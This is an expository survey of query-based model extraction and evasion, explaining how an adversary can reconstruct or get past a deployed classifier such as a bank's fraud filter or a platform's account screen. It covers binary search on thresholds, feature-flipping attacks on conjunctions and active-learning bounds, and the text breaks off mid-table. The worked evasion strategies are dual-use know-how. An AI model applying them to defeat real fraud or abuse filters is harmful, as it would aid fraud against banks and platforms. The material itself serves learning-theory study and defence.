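# How an Adversary Learns or Evades a Deployed Classifier Through Queries: The Learning-Theoretic Models

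## The deployed classifier as a source of answers

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Banks use classifiers to pass or block card payments, email providers use them to catch spam, and online platforms use them to screen new accounts. In the simplest case, the categories are accept and reject. The defender, who deploys the classifier, usually keeps the rule secret but has to answer the inputs that arrive. Each answer reveals a little about the decision boundary, the surface that separates accepted inputs from rejected ones. An adversary who chooses inputs well and keeps the answers can reconstruct that boundary.

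Computer scientists have studied learning from queries since the 1980s, mostly assuming a cooperative teacher. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, treated it as an attack. They trained models on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, then rebuilt them as an outsider would, from the replies to queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, formally defined the attack and connected it to the older theory.

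### Finding a threshold in ten queries

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses a fraud filter as a minimal case. The filter gives every transaction a risk score x between 0 and 1 and accepts the transaction when x is below a threshold b. The adversary knows the form of this rule but not the value of b. It can submit any score it chooses and see whether the filter accepts it. Learning theorists call this a membership query, which is a request for the classifier's label on any input the adversary constructs.

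Suppose the filter's threshold b is 0.637. The adversary sends 0.5 and the filter accepts, so b is above 0.5. It sends 0.75, the midpoint of what is left, and the filter rejects, so b is at most 0.75. An accept at 0.625 and a reject at 0.6875 narrow the range to a sixteenth of the original. This is binary search, and every answer halves the interval. After ten queries the interval runs from about 0.6367 to 0.6377, a width of 1/1024. Ten more queries would bring the width below a millionth.

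No other scheme does better in the worst case. Distinguishing a thousand possible positions of b takes at least ten yes-or-no answers, because nine answers can come out in only 512 different ways, while ten can come out in 1,024. In general, locating b to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, and *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) gives logarithmic growth in 1/ε as the minimum for most non-trivial kinds of classifier.

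An adversary that cannot choose its inputs needs more examples to locate the threshold b. Suppose it watches transactions whose scores are drawn uniformly at random from [0,1] and sees the filter's decision on each. Only examples close to b help. Mohri explains in *Advanced Machine Learning* that locating the threshold to within ε requires at least one example within ε of it, and such examples appear at a rate proportional to ε. A precision of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of a thousand examples. Even after a thousand draws, there is a 37% chance that none has landed in the interval of length 0.001 just below b, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 draws.

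Query access worries defenders because of the gap between 1/ε and log(1/ε), but that gap is a best case. Zhu (2023) cautions in *Interactive Machine Learning* that such exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple classifiers and under favourable noise conditions. How far the savings extend depends on the set of rules the hidden classifier might come from.

### Hypothesis classes and what it means to learn one

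That set is the hypothesis class. For the fraud filter, it contains one classifier for every b in [0,1]. A bank that scores two kinds of risk, x₁ and x₂, might instead accept when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ < b, where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The boundary is then a line, or a hyperplane if there are more features. A classifier that accepts the points on one side of a hyperplane is called a halfspace, so the threshold filter is a halfspace in one dimension.

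Hypothesis classes are usually infinite, so the number of hypotheses in a class is a poor measure of how hard it is to learn. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because b can be chosen to accept or reject any single score, but no choice of b accepts the higher of two scores and rejects the lower.

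For halfspaces in the plane, d is 3. If three points form a triangle, then for each of the eight ways to label them, some line separates the accepted points from the rejected ones. No set of four points allows all sixteen labelings. If one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all three corners. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to be on both sides. The same argument in p dimensions gives d = p + 1. Some authors, including Chandrasekaran and colleagues, require the hyperplane to pass through the origin, which lowers d to p.

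The number of parameters in a class of classifiers can be a misleading guide to its VC dimension, d. The classifiers on the line that accept x when sin(ax) is positive have only one parameter, a, but together they form a class of infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can fit any labelling of suitably spaced points. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, identified a finite d as the essential condition for learning from random examples whatever their distribution, so d appears in most counts of examples or queries.

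"Learning" in that statement means probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution it does not know. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a classifier whose error on that distribution exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most ε. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but the guarantee must hold for every distribution. When the labels come from a classifier in the class, the best possible error is zero, so the learner only needs an error of at most ε. An adversary who has guessed the right class is in this easier position, because every label is the deployed classifier's own decision.

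Gaikwad adapts the definition to an adversary. The adversary ε-learns the hidden classifier if, with probability at least 2/3, it outputs a classifier that disagrees with the hidden one on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution μ. This distribution is used to measure disagreement and does not restrict the adversary's queries.

How precisely the adversary must locate b depends on μ. If scores are spread evenly, the disagreement between the true b and a guess is the distance between them. But if only one transaction in a hundred scores above 0.5, a single accepted query at 0.5 completes the task for ε = 0.01, since any guess above 0.5 agrees with the filter on the other 99% of the traffic. The adversary still cannot tell whether b is 0.51 or 0.99, so its copy of the filter is good for ordinary customers but poor for the risky payments a fraudster would care about.

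### Queries and computing time

Query complexity is the number of queries needed to reach a stated goal, whatever the computing time. For the fraud filter the distinction hardly matters, because everything the adversary knows is an interval described by two numbers. In richer classes, a goal that needs few queries can take far too much computing time. For example, if some input always splits the remaining candidates evenly, a hundred queries are enough to identify the hidden classifier in a list of 2¹⁰⁰, but going through the list to find each splitting input would be infeasible. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, describes this as a practical obstacle because the set of classifiers consistent with the answers so far is unmanageably large in most cases of interest. A common workaround is to store only the labelled examples and run an ordinary learning algorithm on them whenever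 the adversary needs to know whether a label is still in doubt.

A proof that an attack needs few queries does not show that the attack is practical, because it may still need too much computation. A proof that every attack needs many queries is more useful to a defender, since it holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Queries can also take longer than the computation. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked Amazon's service, most of the running time was spent waiting for replies, which took about 100 milliseconds each.

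### Constructed inputs and natural ones

In the comparison of ten queries with a thousand random examples, the adversary given random examples could neither choose which points to ask about nor make up its own. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) distinguishes these two abilities. In query synthesis, another name for learning with membership queries, the learner generates its inputs from scratch. In the pool-based setting, it has a collection of unlabelled inputs from the natural distribution and picks which ones to have labelled. In the stream-based setting, natural inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to ask for each label as the input arrives.

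An adversary can learn a threshold with few labels just by choosing which existing points to query. In Dasgupta's version of binary search, the adversary sorts a pool of unlabelled points, queries the median, and continues in the half where the labels must switch. This takes about 20 labels where random labelling would need a million. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives a bound of log₂(m) + 1 labels for a pool of m points, after which the learner can infer the rest. If the points arrive in a stream, the adversary needs slightly more labels. It has to query a new score only when that score is the closest so far to the threshold b on its own side, which happens about 14 times on average in the first thousand arrivals when b = 0.637.

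But the adversary needs a pool of unlabelled data to choose queries from. Theorists of active learning usually assume such data is readily available, which is reasonable for a company with many unread documents but less so for a fraudster who has never seen another customer's payments. A pool also limits precision, because the adversary cannot locate b more finely than the gap between two neighbouring points. An adversary who constructs queries avoids both limits.

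Researchers moved away from query synthesis, in which the learner constructs its own inputs, because people could not always label the results. Settles recounts that in 1992 Baum and Lang asked people to label images of handwritten characters composed by a neural network, and many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol. A deployed classifier returns a label whether its input is gibberish or a real transaction. For this reason, Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that query synthesis is the right model of an attacker who knows nothing about the natural distribution. A theorem that gives the minimum number of queries for a learner confined to natural inputs therefore does not automatically apply to an adversary who can construct its own.

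### Five choices behind every model

The source of the inputs is one of five things that an author has to settle before any count of queries means anything.

- What the adversary knows beforehand. The fraudster above knows that the filter is a threshold and that low scores pass. Tramèr and colleagues also consider adversaries who do not know the type of model, or how the service turns raw data into features. This knowledge does a great deal of work. If the filter might accept only one narrow band of scores, halving has nothing to steer by until some query happens to land in the band.
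- Which inputs it may send. Apart from the difference between constructed and natural inputs, Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, which set the features themselves, from indirect ones. A real fraudster submits a payment, and the bank's software computes x from it. Hitting a score of exactly 0.6377 may be impossible.
- What comes back. The answer may be a bare label, or a label with a confidence value, which Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned in 2016. If the bank's reply included the distance b − x, one query would replace ten. A defender can also withhold the label on some queries, for instance by sending the transaction for review.
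- What counts as success. Tramèr and colleagues measure error both on data like the training data and on inputs spread uniformly over the whole feature space. For halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also use the distance between the true and the recovered weights. The goal may instead be a single accepted input.
- What counts as cost. Usually it is the number of queries. At the minimum price that Google set in 2016, $0.50 per thousand, ten queries cost half a cent and a thousand cost half a dollar, so the fee alone would stop nobody. A rejected payment that gets a card blocked is a different matter. Waiting counts too: binary search needs ten rounds of question and answer, whereas an adversary who sends 31 evenly spaced scores at once, and then 31 more inside the surviving gap, reaches the same precision in two rounds with 62 queries.

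### Copying the filter and getting past it

Adversaries have two main goals, extraction and evasion. Extraction means reconstructing the hidden classifier, exactly or approximately, from its answers. Tramèr and colleagues list several motives for it: to avoid paying for further predictions, to learn about the private training data, or to prepare an evasion. Evasion means finding an accepted input that is close to, or nearly as good for the adversary as, the one the adversary wanted accepted. For example, a fraudster whose payment scores 0.9 wants to change it just enough that the score falls below b.

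With a single score, extraction and near-optimal evasion are nearly the same task, because the accepted payment closest to the fraudster's own lies at the threshold b, and finding it means finding b. The tasks can differ when there are many features, since the fraudster needs to learn only the part of the boundary near its own payment. Whether near-optimal evasion then takes fewer queries than extraction depends on the class of classifiers.

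A learning adversary queries an unknown classifier to reconstruct it, while a gaming adversary already knows the classifier and changes an input just enough to get it accepted.

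## Learning a hidden classifier with membership queries

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out the standard model of a learner who must recover a hidden classifier perfectly. The learner knows a hypothesis class that contains the classifier, asks questions about the classifier, and then names one member of the class as its only guess. The guess must agree with the hidden classifier on every input. Angluin calls this exact identification, and most later authors call it exact learning. She had in mind a program questioning a human expert, but the mathematics is the same when an adversary queries a fraud filter. Tramèr and colleagues point out that users of a prediction service that returns only labels are in this setting.

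Angluin also defines the equivalence query, in which the adversary submits a whole classifier and asks whether it is the hidden one. The reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the two classifiers disagree. In one of her examples, the hidden rule determines which of two poker hands wins. To make a membership query, the adversary deals two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. To make an equivalence query, the adversary proposes a rule, such as "the first hand wins if it holds two or three cards of equal value". If the rule is wrong, the reply is a deal on which it fails.

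If the adversary may submit any classifier as an equivalence query, it can identify the hidden classifier among N candidates with about log₂N queries. Each time, it submits the majority vote of the remaining candidates, and any counterexample rules out at least half of them.

A real adversary has no equivalence queries, because no bank will check a fraudster's copy of its filter. Many of the known fast algorithms for exact learning rely on equivalence queries, but an adversary can still run these algorithms if it replaces each equivalence query with random tests. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) lists such algorithms for decision trees, finite automata and several kinds of logical formula.

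### Replacing an equivalence query with random tests

The adversary first picks an error level ε, a failure probability δ and a source of random inputs. When the algorithm calls for its i-th equivalence query, on a hypothesis h, the adversary does the following.

1. It draws q = ⌈(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)/ε⌉ random inputs and sends each to the deployed classifier.
2. If some answer differs from h's label, that input is a counterexample. The adversary hands it to the algorithm and carries on.
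3. If every answer matches, the adversary stops and keeps h.

Suppose h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs from the source. Each test misses the error with probability at most 1 − ε, so all q tests miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is at most δ/2ⁱ for this choice of q. These bounds sum to at most δ over all i. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversary never stops on a hypothesis with error above ε.

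For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis takes 369 tests and the tenth takes 993. Ten hypotheses together take 6,813.

In return, the adversary's copy is no longer exact but only probably approximately correct (PAC), and only for inputs like those it drew. If it has no real transactions to test with, it can draw feature values uniformly at random, but then the guarantee covers uniform inputs and may mean little for real traffic. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the general theorem that any class efficiently exactly learnable with membership and equivalence queries is efficiently PAC-learnable from random examples and membership queries.

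Bshouty also describes a way to replace equivalence queries and still learn the classifier exactly. For each hypothesis h, the adversary prepares a test set on which every other classifier in the class differs from h at least once. An algorithm that uses m membership queries and e equivalence queries can then run on at most m + es membership queries alone, where s is the size of the largest test set. But for some classes, s is almost as large as the input space.

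### Conjunctions: one query per feature

Some classes, such as conjunctions, can be learned without equivalence queries. A conjunction accepts an input when all of its conditions hold. Suppose a platform screens new accounts on five yes/no features: a verified email address (x₁), a profile photo (x₂), a disposable phone number (x₃), a matching billing country (x₄) and a referral code (x₅). The hidden rule accepts an account when x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1. The adversary knows only that the rule is a conjunction, and it has one account that passed, with features 1 1 0 1 0.

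*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes the attack. The adversary starts from an input that satisfies the conjunction and flips one feature at a time, restoring each before flipping the next. If a flip changes the classifier's answer, that feature is part of the conjunction.

| Feature flipped | Input sent | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 1 0 1 0 | reject | the rule requires x₁ = 1 |
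| x₂ | 1 0 0 1 0 | accept | the rule ignores x₂ |
| x₃ | 1 1 1 1 0 | reject | the rule requires x₃ = 0 |
| x₄ | 1 1 0 0 0 | reject | the rule requires x₄ = 1 |
| x₅ | 1 1 0 1 1 | accept | the rule ignores x₅ |

Five queries identify the rule, and n queries identify a conjunction over n features. No method can always do better from the same starting point. Given an accepted input, each feature is either required at its current value or ignored, which leaves 2ⁿ possible rules, and n yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most 2ⁿ of them. The adversary can also send all n queries at once, since none depends on an earlier answer. (In Lowd and Meek's own setting, the conjunction describes the messages that a spam filter flags, so the starting input is a flagged message.)

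If most features are irrelevant, flipping them one by one takes more queries than necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 features and at most three matter. The adversary can flip 500 at once, and if the classifier still accepts, all 500 are irrelevant. This is group testing, which Bshouty traces to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman on screening American recruits for syphilis with pooled blood samples. The adversary splits the features into halves, keeps each half that causes a rejection, and splits again. With at most three relevant features, it never has more than three groups to split, so each of the ten rounds takes at most six queries, for a total of at most 60. There are 166,667,501 ways to choose at most three features out of 1,000, so no method can always succeed with fewer than 28 accept-or-reject queries.

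All of this depends on having an accepted input to start from. A conjunction of k conditions accepts only one input in 2ᵏ, so a random account passes the three-condition rule one time in eight, but would pass a twenty-condition rule about one time in a million. Bshouty shows that without a starting input, any method needs at least on the order of 2ᵏ·log n queries. Lowd and Meek give their adversary one input of each label and consider this a mild assumption in most domains. That seems right for account screening, since a fraudster can usually open one honest account.

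### Monotone formulas, decision trees and automata

A monotone k-DNF formula accepts an input when at least one of several conjunctions holds, where each conjunction requires up to k particular features to be on and none to be off. Lowd and Meek note that an adversary can learn such a formula with on the order of nᵏ queries by trying every conjunction. For each set of at most k features, the adversary sends the input with those features on and all others off. The classifier accepts exactly when the set contains one of the hidden conjunctions, so the hidden conjunctions are the accepted sets that contain no smaller accepted set. With 100 features, this takes 5,051 queries for k = 2 and 166,751 for k = 3.

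Angluin avoids this growth in k by using equivalence queries. The adversary begins with the hypothesis that rejects everything, so the counterexample is an input that the hidden classifier accepts. The adversary turns off that input's features one at a time, leaving each one off if the classifier still accepts. The features still on at the end form one of the hidden conjunctions, which the adversary adds to its hypothesis before making another equivalence query. Learning m conjunctions over n features takes at most mn membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries.

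Blanc, Koch and colleagues show in *The Query Complexity of Certification* that a local search of this kind can do no better than n queries on a monotone classifier. They give another method that needs on the order of k⁸·log n queries, where k bounds the number of features whose values are enough to determine the classifier's answer. This is a large improvement in theory, but k⁸ is already 6,561 at k = 3, so even if the hidden constant is 1, the new method uses fewer queries only when there are more than about 100,000 features.

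Angluin also proves that the counterexamples are essential. She arranges 2n features in n pairs. The classifier accepts any input that has both features of some pair on, and it also accepts one secret combination that takes a single feature from each pair. The adversary can learn about the secret combination only by querying the 2ⁿ inputs with exactly one feature on in every pair, and the classifier rejects all but one of them. With 40 features, the adversary may need 1,048,575 membership queries to find the secret combination.

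Random tests would not help here. A hypothesis that omits the secret combination is wrong on one input in 2⁴⁰, so it passes practically any number of uniform tests. It meets the PAC standard, but an adversary who wanted the secret combination has learned nothing about it.

Decision trees are harder to attack than conjunctions, but membership queries are enough if the tree is shallow. A tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the result, and its depth t is the largest number of tests on any path. Kushilevitz and Mansour found an algorithm that recovers the tree's labels without reconstructing its branches. In Bshouty's account of it, the two labels are written as +1 and −1. The parity of a set of features is +1 if an even number of them are on and −1 if an odd number are. Any classifier on yes/no features equals a weighted sum of parities, and the weight of each parity is the average,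 over all inputs, of the label times the parity.

For a tree of depth t, every weight is a multiple of 1/2ᵗ and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so at most 4ᵗ weights are non-zero. Once the adversary knows which sets of features have non-zero weights, it can recover each weight exactly by estimating it from random queries and rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/2ᵗ.

Finding those sets is the hard part, because there are about nᵗ candidates. The adversary splits them into sets that contain the first feature and sets that do not, then splits on the second feature, and so on. At each stage it tests whether a branch contains any non-zero weight. It draws two random settings of the features considered so far and completes both with the same random setting of the rest. It queries both inputs, multiplies each label by the parity of the branch's features in that input, and multiplies the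 two results. The average of this product over many such pairs is the sum of the squared weights in the branch. If the sum is zero, the adversary drops the branch, so it never follows more than 4ᵗ branches at any stage.

The algorithm takes on the order of 2⁶ᵗ·n queries and has a small chance of failure. Later randomised methods reduce 2⁶ᵗ to about 2²ᵗ, with extra factors in t and log n, while Bshouty gives a lower bound of order 2ᵗ·log n. A shallow tree therefore gives a defender little protection, even with many features, because the number of queries grows exponentially only in the depth t. The adversary must still construct its inputs, because two natural inputs that agree on a long list of features will be rare.

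An adversary limited to membership queries may need exponentially many of them to learn a finite automaton. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects according to the state it ends in. Angluin's earlier L* algorithm learns any automaton exactly with membership and equivalence queries, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. But an automaton with only n + 2 states can accept a single binary string of length n and reject everything else. Without equivalence queries, the adversary has to guess that string like a password and may need 2ⁿ − 1 attempts.

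### Counting candidates, and where counting fails

The counting argument used for the fraud filter's threshold also gives the simplest lower bound for any class C. Identifying one classifier in C takes at least log₂|C| queries. Randomness hardly helps, since Bshouty shows that an adversary that only has to succeed with probability 3/4 still needs at least log₂|C| − 1 queries.

Some classes meet the bound exactly. Suppose the hidden classifier counts how many features in an unknown subset of the n features are on, and accepts either the odd counts or the even ones. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ such classifiers. The adversary can identify the right one with n + 1 queries by sending the input with every feature off, then each input with a single feature on. Counting also gives a lower bound based on the VC dimension. A class with VC dimension d can label some set of d points in every possible way, so it has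 at least 2ᵈ members, and learning it exactly takes at least d queries.

Both bounds can be far too low. One example is the class of classifiers that accept exactly one of N inputs. For N = 1,024, the counting bound is 10. The VC dimension is 1, because classifiers in the class can accept or reject any single input, but none accepts two. Yet Angluin proves that the adversary needs N − 1 queries, or 1,023.

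In her proof, the defender has not yet decided which point to accept. It answers "reject" to every query while at least two candidates remain, and each answer eliminates at most one candidate. A real defender has fixed the point in advance, but for any fixed order of queries, some choice of point produces the same rejections. If the defender picks the point at random, the adversary needs about 512 queries on average.

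If the inputs are evenly spread and ε is at least 1/1,024, the adversary can learn an approximate copy without making any queries, by outputting "reject everything". The class can therefore have a VC dimension of 1 and still be hard to learn exactly, because VC dimension measures the difficulty of ε-learning. A single equivalence query on "reject everything" would return the accepted point. But if the adversary may submit only members of the class, it again needs N − 1 queries.

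*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies a requirement between approximate and exact learning. The learner sees only accepted examples and may make membership queries. Its copy of the hidden classifier may miss a fraction ε of the accepted examples, but it must never accept an input that the original rejects. A fraudster who loses a card with every rejected payment would want a copy like this.

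This requirement makes another simple class impossible to learn. The class contains the classifier that accepts everything and every classifier that rejects exactly one point. Its VC dimension is 1, but on an infinite set of inputs no fixed number of queries is enough, because any point the adversary has not seen or queried might be the rejected one. The adversary also cannot learn halfspaces in two or more dimensions from accepted examples alone, but it can if it also makes membership queries, and the number it needs grows only polynomially with the dimension and with the logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ. Hanneke and colleagues describe this as unusual, because membership queries normally make a class easier to learn without changing whether it is learnable.

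### Teaching dimension

The one-point class needs N − 1 queries, which neither its size nor its VC dimension explains. The explanation starts with the teaching dimension, which *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1991) defines as the smallest number of labelled inputs with which a helpful teacher can identify any classifier in a class. An adversary cannot be sure of learning the classifier with fewer queries, because a teacher could use the same queries and answers to identify it.

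For the one-point class, however, the teaching dimension is 1, because the teacher only needs to show the accepted point. An adversary does not know which point that is, so the classifier rejects most of the points the adversary queries.

The extended teaching dimension (ETD) is defined over every possible labelling g of the inputs, including labellings that no classifier in the class produces. For each g, there is a minimum number of inputs whose labels under g leave at most one classifier in the class consistent. The ETD is the largest of these minimums. In the one-point class, the worst g is "reject everything", and ruling out all but one candidate takes N − 1 rejected points.

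The ETD is a lower bound on the number of queries. If the answers follow g, the adversary cannot stop while two candidates fit them, so its queries must include enough inputs to leave at most one. Bshouty credits Moshkov with the matching upper bound:

max(ETD, log₂|C|) ≤ queries needed ≤ (ETD / log₂ETD) · log₂|C| + ETD

The strategy behind the upper bound is to query, at each step, an input that splits the remaining candidates reasonably evenly. If there is no such input, then on each input a large majority of the candidates agree, and the adversary takes that majority vote as g. It then queries a smallest set of inputs that leaves at most one candidate consistent with g. If all the answers match g, at most one candidate is left. Any answer that differs from g eliminates nearly all the candidates.

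The three classes below each have 1,024 members, so counting gives 10 queries for all of them.

| Class | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | ETD | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,023 ordered scores | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Conjunctions over 10 features that accept a given input | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one of 1,024 points accepted | 1 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Thresholds have an ETD of 2 because a neighbouring pair of scores, one accepted and one rejected, fixes the threshold. The bounds are therefore 10 and 22 queries. For the one-point class, they are 1,023 and about 2,046. The lower bound is not always achievable, since Moshkov constructed classes that need as many queries as the upper bound allows, up to a constant factor.

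When the adversary can also make equivalence queries, a related measure applies. *How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996) uses it to characterise the classes learnable with polynomially many queries of both kinds, and Arias, Feigelson and colleagues call it certificate complexity.

Computing the best sequence of queries is NP-complete, according to Bshouty. An adversary can instead always query the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. This takes at most ln|C| times the optimal number of queries, where |C| is the number of candidates, or about 7 times the optimal number for 1,024 candidates. The adversary has to work through the whole list of candidates, so this method is no use against very large classes.

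### Dropping the assumptions

In this model, the adversary knows the hypothesis class, receives noiseless answers and can query any input. The lower bounds still hold if the class is larger than the adversary thought, because extra candidates can only make exact learning harder. If the class were unrestricted, the adversary would have to query all 2ⁿ inputs, since any input it skipped could have either label.

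The algorithms are more fragile, and they can fail without warning. Suppose the account screen also accepts anyone with both a profile photo and a referral code (x₂ = 1 and x₅ = 1). The five queries in the conjunction example would return the same answers, so the adversary would infer the same conjunction, which would now be wrong on 7 of the 32 possible accounts.

Twenty uniformly random queries would expose the mistake more than 99% of the time. Random testing requires no assumption about the class, so an adversary can check any copy this way, however it was made. If the copy fails, though, the adversary does not learn which class to try next. *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (2023) addresses learners whose class may not contain the hidden classifier. Its algorithms can also be converted to exact learning with both kinds of query, but they then take time poly(n)·2^(n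 − n^0.99), which is still exponential, though less than the 2ⁿ of exhaustive search.

Noise in the answers, whether accidental or added by the defender, does similar damage. One wrong answer in the conjunction attack makes the adversary add a feature that the rule ignores or drop one that it requires. The lower bounds also hold here, because an adversary with correct answers could add the noise itself, so noise cannot make its task easier.

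Angluin acknowledges, as do Lowd and Meek, that being able to construct any input is often unrealistic. Angluin's example is a program that would have to produce a simulated X-ray showing exactly the features it wants to ask about. On the account screen, the sign-up form may reject anyone without a verified email address, so every account the adversary can open has x₁ = 1. The adversary then cannot tell whether the rule requires x₁, but it doesn't need to know, because the answer makes no difference to any account it can open.

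Losing inputs can increase the number of queries by much more than that. Take the one-point class with N = 1,024 and add ten special inputs whose labels give the accepted point's position in binary. The adversary can then identify the classifier with ten queries, but if it cannot construct those ten inputs, it needs 1,023. The conjunction and decision-tree attacks also depend on particular inputs that the adversary may be unable to produce, whereas random testing needs only a supply of ordinary ones.

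## Active learning as a model of extraction

An adversary that cannot construct inputs may still have plenty of real ones. For example, a merchant with a file of past payments can resubmit any of them and see whether the bank's filter accepts it. Learning theorists call this active learning, whether the adversary picks its queries from a pool, like this file, or from a stream. They usually count only the labels it requests. The adversary aims to ε-learn the classifier rather than learn it exactly, because real inputs cannot distinguish two classifiers that differ only on inputs that never occur.

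### Asking only where the candidates disagree

In 1994 Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a simple rule for choosing which labels to request, now called CAL after their initials. The adversary keeps track of the version space, which is the set of classifiers in the hypothesis class that agree with all the labels so far. When a natural input x arrives, the adversary requests its label only if some classifiers in the version space disagree on x. Otherwise, it infers the label they all give.

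1. If every classifier in the version space gives x the same label, the adversary records that label without a query.
2. If two of them disagree on x, the adversary queries x and discards the classifiers that got it wrong.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) summarizes the principle as never requesting a label that the adversary can deduce from what it already knows. The inputs whose labels it cannot deduce form the region of disagreement.

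Suppose the adversary has seen the fraud filter, whose hidden threshold is 0.637, accept a payment that scores 0.41 and reject one that scores 0.78. Any threshold between those scores is consistent with both results, so the region of disagreement runs from 0.41 to 0.78. The filter is certain to accept a payment that scores 0.22 and reject one that scores 0.90, so the adversary queries neither. The adversary can't yet predict the result for a payment that scores 0.60, so it queries that one. The filter accepts the payment, and the region shrinks to the scores between 0.60 and 0.78.

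CAL queries any input whose label is in doubt, rather than looking for the most informative one. On thresholds, it needs only about 14 labels for a thousand payments, while binary search over the same pool needs at most 10.

### The disagreement coefficient

How many labels CAL needs depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient θ. Let h* be the hidden classifier and μ the distribution of natural inputs. Let B(h*, r) be the set of classifiers in the class that disagree with h* on at most a fraction r of inputs, and let DIS(B(h*, r)) be the set of inputs on which some two of those classifiers disagree. Then

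θ(ε) = the supremum, over all r > ε, of μ(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r

If θ is small, classifiers that are nearly right disagree only in a small region. If θ is large, they may disagree among themselves about almost every input, even though each is nearly right.

For thresholds on scores spread uniformly over [0,1], θ is 2. The classifiers within r of the true threshold b are the thresholds between b − r and b + r. They disagree about the scores in that interval, which has mass 2r, and 2r/r = 2. (When r is so large that the interval runs past 0 or 1, the ratio is lower.)

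Now suppose the filter accepts only a narrow band of scores of width w, and the class contains every interval. For r above w, an interval of length r − w anywhere else in [0,1] disagrees with the filter on w + (r − w) = r of the inputs, so B(h*, r) contains a short interval around every score. This puts every score in doubt and makes the ratio 1/r. For r below w, only scores within r of one of the band's two ends are in doubt, and the ratio is at most 4. The coefficient is therefore about 1/ε when the band is no wider than ε, and otherwise the larger of 1/w and 4. A band of width 0.2 gives θ = 5, and one of width 0.001 gives θ = 1,000 for any ε up to 0.001.

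*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a version of CAL in which each round at least halves the mass of the region of disagreement. Suppose the region has mass p. The adversary waits for about θ·d·log θ inputs that fall inside it, where d is the VC dimension, and queries them all. By the ordinary PAC bound, every classifier still consistent with the labels is then very likely to be wrong on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of the region. None of these classifiers is wrong outside the region, so each disagrees with h* on at most p/(2θ) of all inputs. The adversary can stop if this is below ε. Otherwise, the definition of θ limits the mass of the new region of disagreement to θ · p/(2θ) = p/2.

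About log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough. Up to constants and a term for the failure probability, the two kinds of learner compare as follows.

- CAL: θ · d · log θ · log(1/ε) labels
- Passive learning from random examples: (d/ε) · log(1/ε) labels

With θ = 2, CAL's count grows only with log(1/ε). With θ = 1/ε, CAL has no advantage at all.

The narrow band shows why. Until a payment lands in the band, every answer is "reject", and the adversary can't infer anything about neighboring scores from a rejected one. CAL therefore queries every payment that arrives until one is accepted, which takes about 1,000 queries on average for a band of width 0.001. After that, the adversary only has to find the two ends of the band, which takes a few dozen more labels. An adversary that starts with one accepted payment avoids the first 1,000 or so queries, although θ is just as large.

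Another measure, the version space compression set size, captures this. It is the smallest number of labelled examples that would leave the same version space as the full set. If a thousand scores have been rejected and none accepted, the size is 1,000, because each rejection rules out intervals that the others allow. Once any score has been accepted, the size is at most 4, because the lowest and highest accepted scores and the nearest rejected score on each side determine the version space. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* reports that this measure sometimes gives a smaller bound than θ does on the number of labels CAL requests.

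### The star number

The disagreement coefficient depends on the traffic and the hidden classifier, and the adversary may know neither. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, introduced the star number, which depends only on the class. It is the largest number s of inputs x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a classifier h₀ and, for each i, another classifier that differs from h₀ on xᵢ but on none of the other listed inputs. If there is no largest number, s is infinite.

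If h₀ is the hidden classifier, each query on a listed input eliminates only one of these alternatives, so the adversary has to rule them out one at a time, as it does for the class of classifiers that accept exactly one point.

For thresholds, s is 2. A threshold between an accepted score and a rejected score can move past either one alone. Of any three scores, two lie on the same side of the threshold, and it cannot pass the farther one without passing the nearer. For intervals, s is infinite because, however many scores are rejected, a tiny interval can accept any one of them alone.

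The star number bounds the labels needed when neither the distribution nor the hidden classifier is under the adversary's control. For an infinite class, and up to constant factors, Hanneke and Yang's theorem for noiseless labels gives

max(min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε)) ≤ labels needed ≤ min(s, d/ε) · log(1/ε)

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Labels in the worst case, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
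| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | log(1/ε) |
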